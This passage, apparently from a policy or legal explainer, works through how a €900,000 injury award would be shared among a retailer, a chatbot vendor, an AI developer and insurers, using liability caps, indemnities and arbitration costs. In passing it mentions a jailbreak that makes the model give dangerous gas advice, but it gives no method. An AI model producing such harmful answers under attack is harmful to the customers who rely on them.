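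### A €900,000 award

Suppose the customer's burns are severe, and a court awards her €900,000 against the retailer and the developer jointly. She collects all of it from the retailer. The retailer buys the model directly from the developer for €5,000 a month, and their contract caps claims at one year's fees, which is €60,000.

If the two companies are equally to blame and the cap doesn't apply, the retailer recovers €450,000 and each company bears half. If the cap applies, the retailer recovers €60,000 and bears €840,000, or 93 per cent of the award. The table shows some other possibilities, excluding legal costs.

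| What happens | Retailer finally pays | Developer finally pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She collects from the retailer; no cap; equal blame | €450,000 | €450,000 |
| She collects from the retailer; no cap; developer 80 per cent to blame | €180,000 | €720,000 |
| She collects from the retailer; cap holds; either division of blame | €840,000 | €60,000 |
| She collects from the developer; retailer's indemnity holds | €900,000 | €0 |
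| She collects from the developer; indemnity holds, but the retailer has only €200,000 | €200,000 | €700,000 |

Once the cap applies, the retailer gets €60,000 whether the developer's share of the blame is 7 per cent or 80 per cent, so it would have little reason to pay experts to rerun the attack on the original model.

The indemnity can matter even more than the cap. If the customer sues the developer, the developer can recover the whole award from the retailer. The developer is then better off than if she had sued the retailer, provided the retailer can pay. The developer's largest losses come when the businesses it supplies can't afford to indemnify it. It therefore has a financial reason to care about which businesses it supplies, but less reason to make the model safer for the solvent ones.

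### Whether the cap would hold

The retailer's recourse under Article 14 of the directive depends on national law, and Anthropic and OpenAI both chose Irish law for their contracts with European customers. Article 12 lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its product agree to waive recourse against that firm. A retailer could argue that this exception would be pointless if developers of any size could get the same protection by contract. The developer would reply that a cap limits recourse without abolishing it, and that businesses are generally free to divide a loss between themselves. The retailer's argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be risky.

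The result also depends on the contract's wording. Anthropic applies its cap to damages related to the contract, and expressly includes negligence and strict product liability. The retailer could argue that it isn't claiming damages under the contract, only the developer's share of a debt they both owed. But Anthropic also excludes indirect and consequential losses entirely. If an arbitrator put the customer's award in that category, the retailer would bear the full €900,000.

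The developer's conduct could matter too, because the cap in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement didn't apply to gross negligence. If a developer had known since March that a simple attack produced dangerous answers about gas, and had ignored it until the accident in June, the cap might not apply to the retailer's claim. An ordinary mistake in testing probably wouldn't count as gross negligence.

Even a valid claim may not be worth bringing. Both companies require arbitration, which for Anthropic's European customers takes place in Dublin. If the retailer spends €40,000 on lawyers and experts and can't recover it, winning the capped amount would leave it only €20,000 better off. Since it would lose the full €40,000 if the claim failed, it would need a better than two-in-three chance of winning. If it could win €450,000, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

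### When a vendor is in the middle

The retailer in the original example bought its chatbot from a vendor, so it may have no contract with the developer. It can't rely on any promise the developer made to the vendor, because OpenAI and Google both state that their agreements give no rights to outsiders. But the developer may be unable to use its liability cap against a retailer that never agreed to it.

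Suppose the customer again collects €900,000 from the retailer, and a court divides the blame equally between the retailer and the developer, with none for the vendor. The retailer claims €450,000 from the developer. If the developer is OpenAI and the vendor bought the model on its May 2025 terms, OpenAI could treat this as an outside claim about the vendor's application and ask the vendor to cover it. The vendor would then owe €450,000 plus OpenAI's legal costs, even though the court found that it did nothing wrong. The vendor could recover this from the retailer only if their contract allowed it, in which case the retailer would be repaying the money it had claimed from OpenAI.

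The vendor should therefore read its contracts with the retailer and the developer together before it sells anything. If it promises the retailer €1 million of cover for injuries and can claim only €60,000 from the developer, it is insuring the retailer for the other €940,000. Few small software companies would knowingly take on that risk for the price of a support chatbot.

When a customer has bought a service through a reseller but also has a direct agreement with Google, Google Cloud isn't liable for damages that the customer "has claimed" from the reseller over the same event. Because the wording is "claimed" rather than "recovered", a retailer that first pursues a nearly bankrupt reseller could weaken its claim against Google without receiving any money.

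### What insurance would change

A contract can move a loss only to a company that can pay it. Liability insurance can provide the money, which helps the injured customer as well as the retailer. If the retailer has €200,000 and no insurance, and the customer can't prove that anyone else is liable, she will never collect most of her €900,000. A policy that pays up to €1 million for injuries would cover the full amount.

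After paying a claim, an insurer normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover money from others, but it gets no better right than the policyholder had. In the example with the €60,000 cap, the cap in the developer's contract also applies to the retailer's insurer, which is left with the same €840,000 loss.

The cap should therefore make the retailer's insurance more expensive. Suppose a retailer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of facing such an award. If blame is shared equally, the insurer expects to bear €45 a year per retailer without the cap and €84 with it. The developer limits its own costs, and its customers pay part of the difference through their premiums.

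Shared models make this kind of risk difficult to insure. If an insurer covers 5,000 retailers at €140 a year each, it collects €700,000 a year. If accidents were unrelated, it would expect one award every two years. But if all 5,000 retailers use the same model and one new attack injures a customer at 1 per cent of them, the insurer faces 50 awards at once. After recovering €60,000 on each, it must still pay €42 million, equal to 60 years of premiums. It could limit the danger by covering retailers that use different models, or by capping its total payout for claims arising from one weakness. A cap would protect the insurer, but the money might run out before some victims were paid.

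A policy's wording matters as much as its coverage limit. A policy that covers stolen data may not cover burns, and one that covers injuries may exclude harm caused by AI. The retailer should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers each of its three losses. An insurer that offers cover has good reason to demand the precautions Microsoft already requires for copyright claims, such as an active jailbreak filter and saved test results. It could also insist on a refund limit.

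### Whether buyers really choose these terms

The best argument for letting contracts divide the loss is that businesses know their own risks and can bargain over the price. If the developer had to cover every customer's refund losses, careful businesses would pay higher prices to subsidise careless ones. A low cap on the developer's liability is sensible for false refunds, because no outsider is hurt if the retailer makes a bad bargain.

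Large buyers can sometimes get better terms. Google's online terms don't apply to customers that have signed a separate offline agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave priority to a customer's order form wherever the two conflicted, so a buyer with enough bargaining power could have negotiated a higher liability cap in the order form.

A small business can usually only accept the vendor's standard terms. OpenAI disregarded any terms a customer put in its own purchase order, and Anthropic can generally change its terms by posting a new version 30 days in advance. Choosing a different vendor doesn't help much either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cap claims at about a year's fees and limit their indemnities to intellectual property. Competitors often copy terms that customers are happy with, so similar terms don't prove that buyers lack power. But if none of the standard contracts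 offers better cover, nobody can tell whether small businesses would pay more for it.

Buyers may also be poorly informed. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave customers an audit report on its security controls on request, but such a report needn't include how often jailbreaks succeed. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests but not have someone else run them, and customers who publish the results must include everything needed to repeat the test. If these rules cover jailbreak tests, a shop without its own experts couldn't hire a tester, and any customer who published a result would have to publish the attack too.

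Caps based on fees are especially hard on small buyers. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, a shop that pays €100 a month can claim at most €1,200, however badly its customer is hurt. Its chatbot has fewer conversations than a large retailer's, so an accident is less likely, but a burn from a patio heater would be just as serious.

Whether higher caps would make models too expensive, as developers might argue, depends on how often people get hurt. If the retailer that pays €60,000 a year had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of facing the €900,000 award, and blame were shared equally, removing the cap would cost the developer an average of €39 a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the fee. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would cost €3,900, or 6.5 per cent. Developers that host their models probably have the best information about which figure is closer. They can afford to cover their share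 of injuries if the risk is tiny, but if it is large, the retailer needs to know that before it lets the chatbot answer questions about gas.
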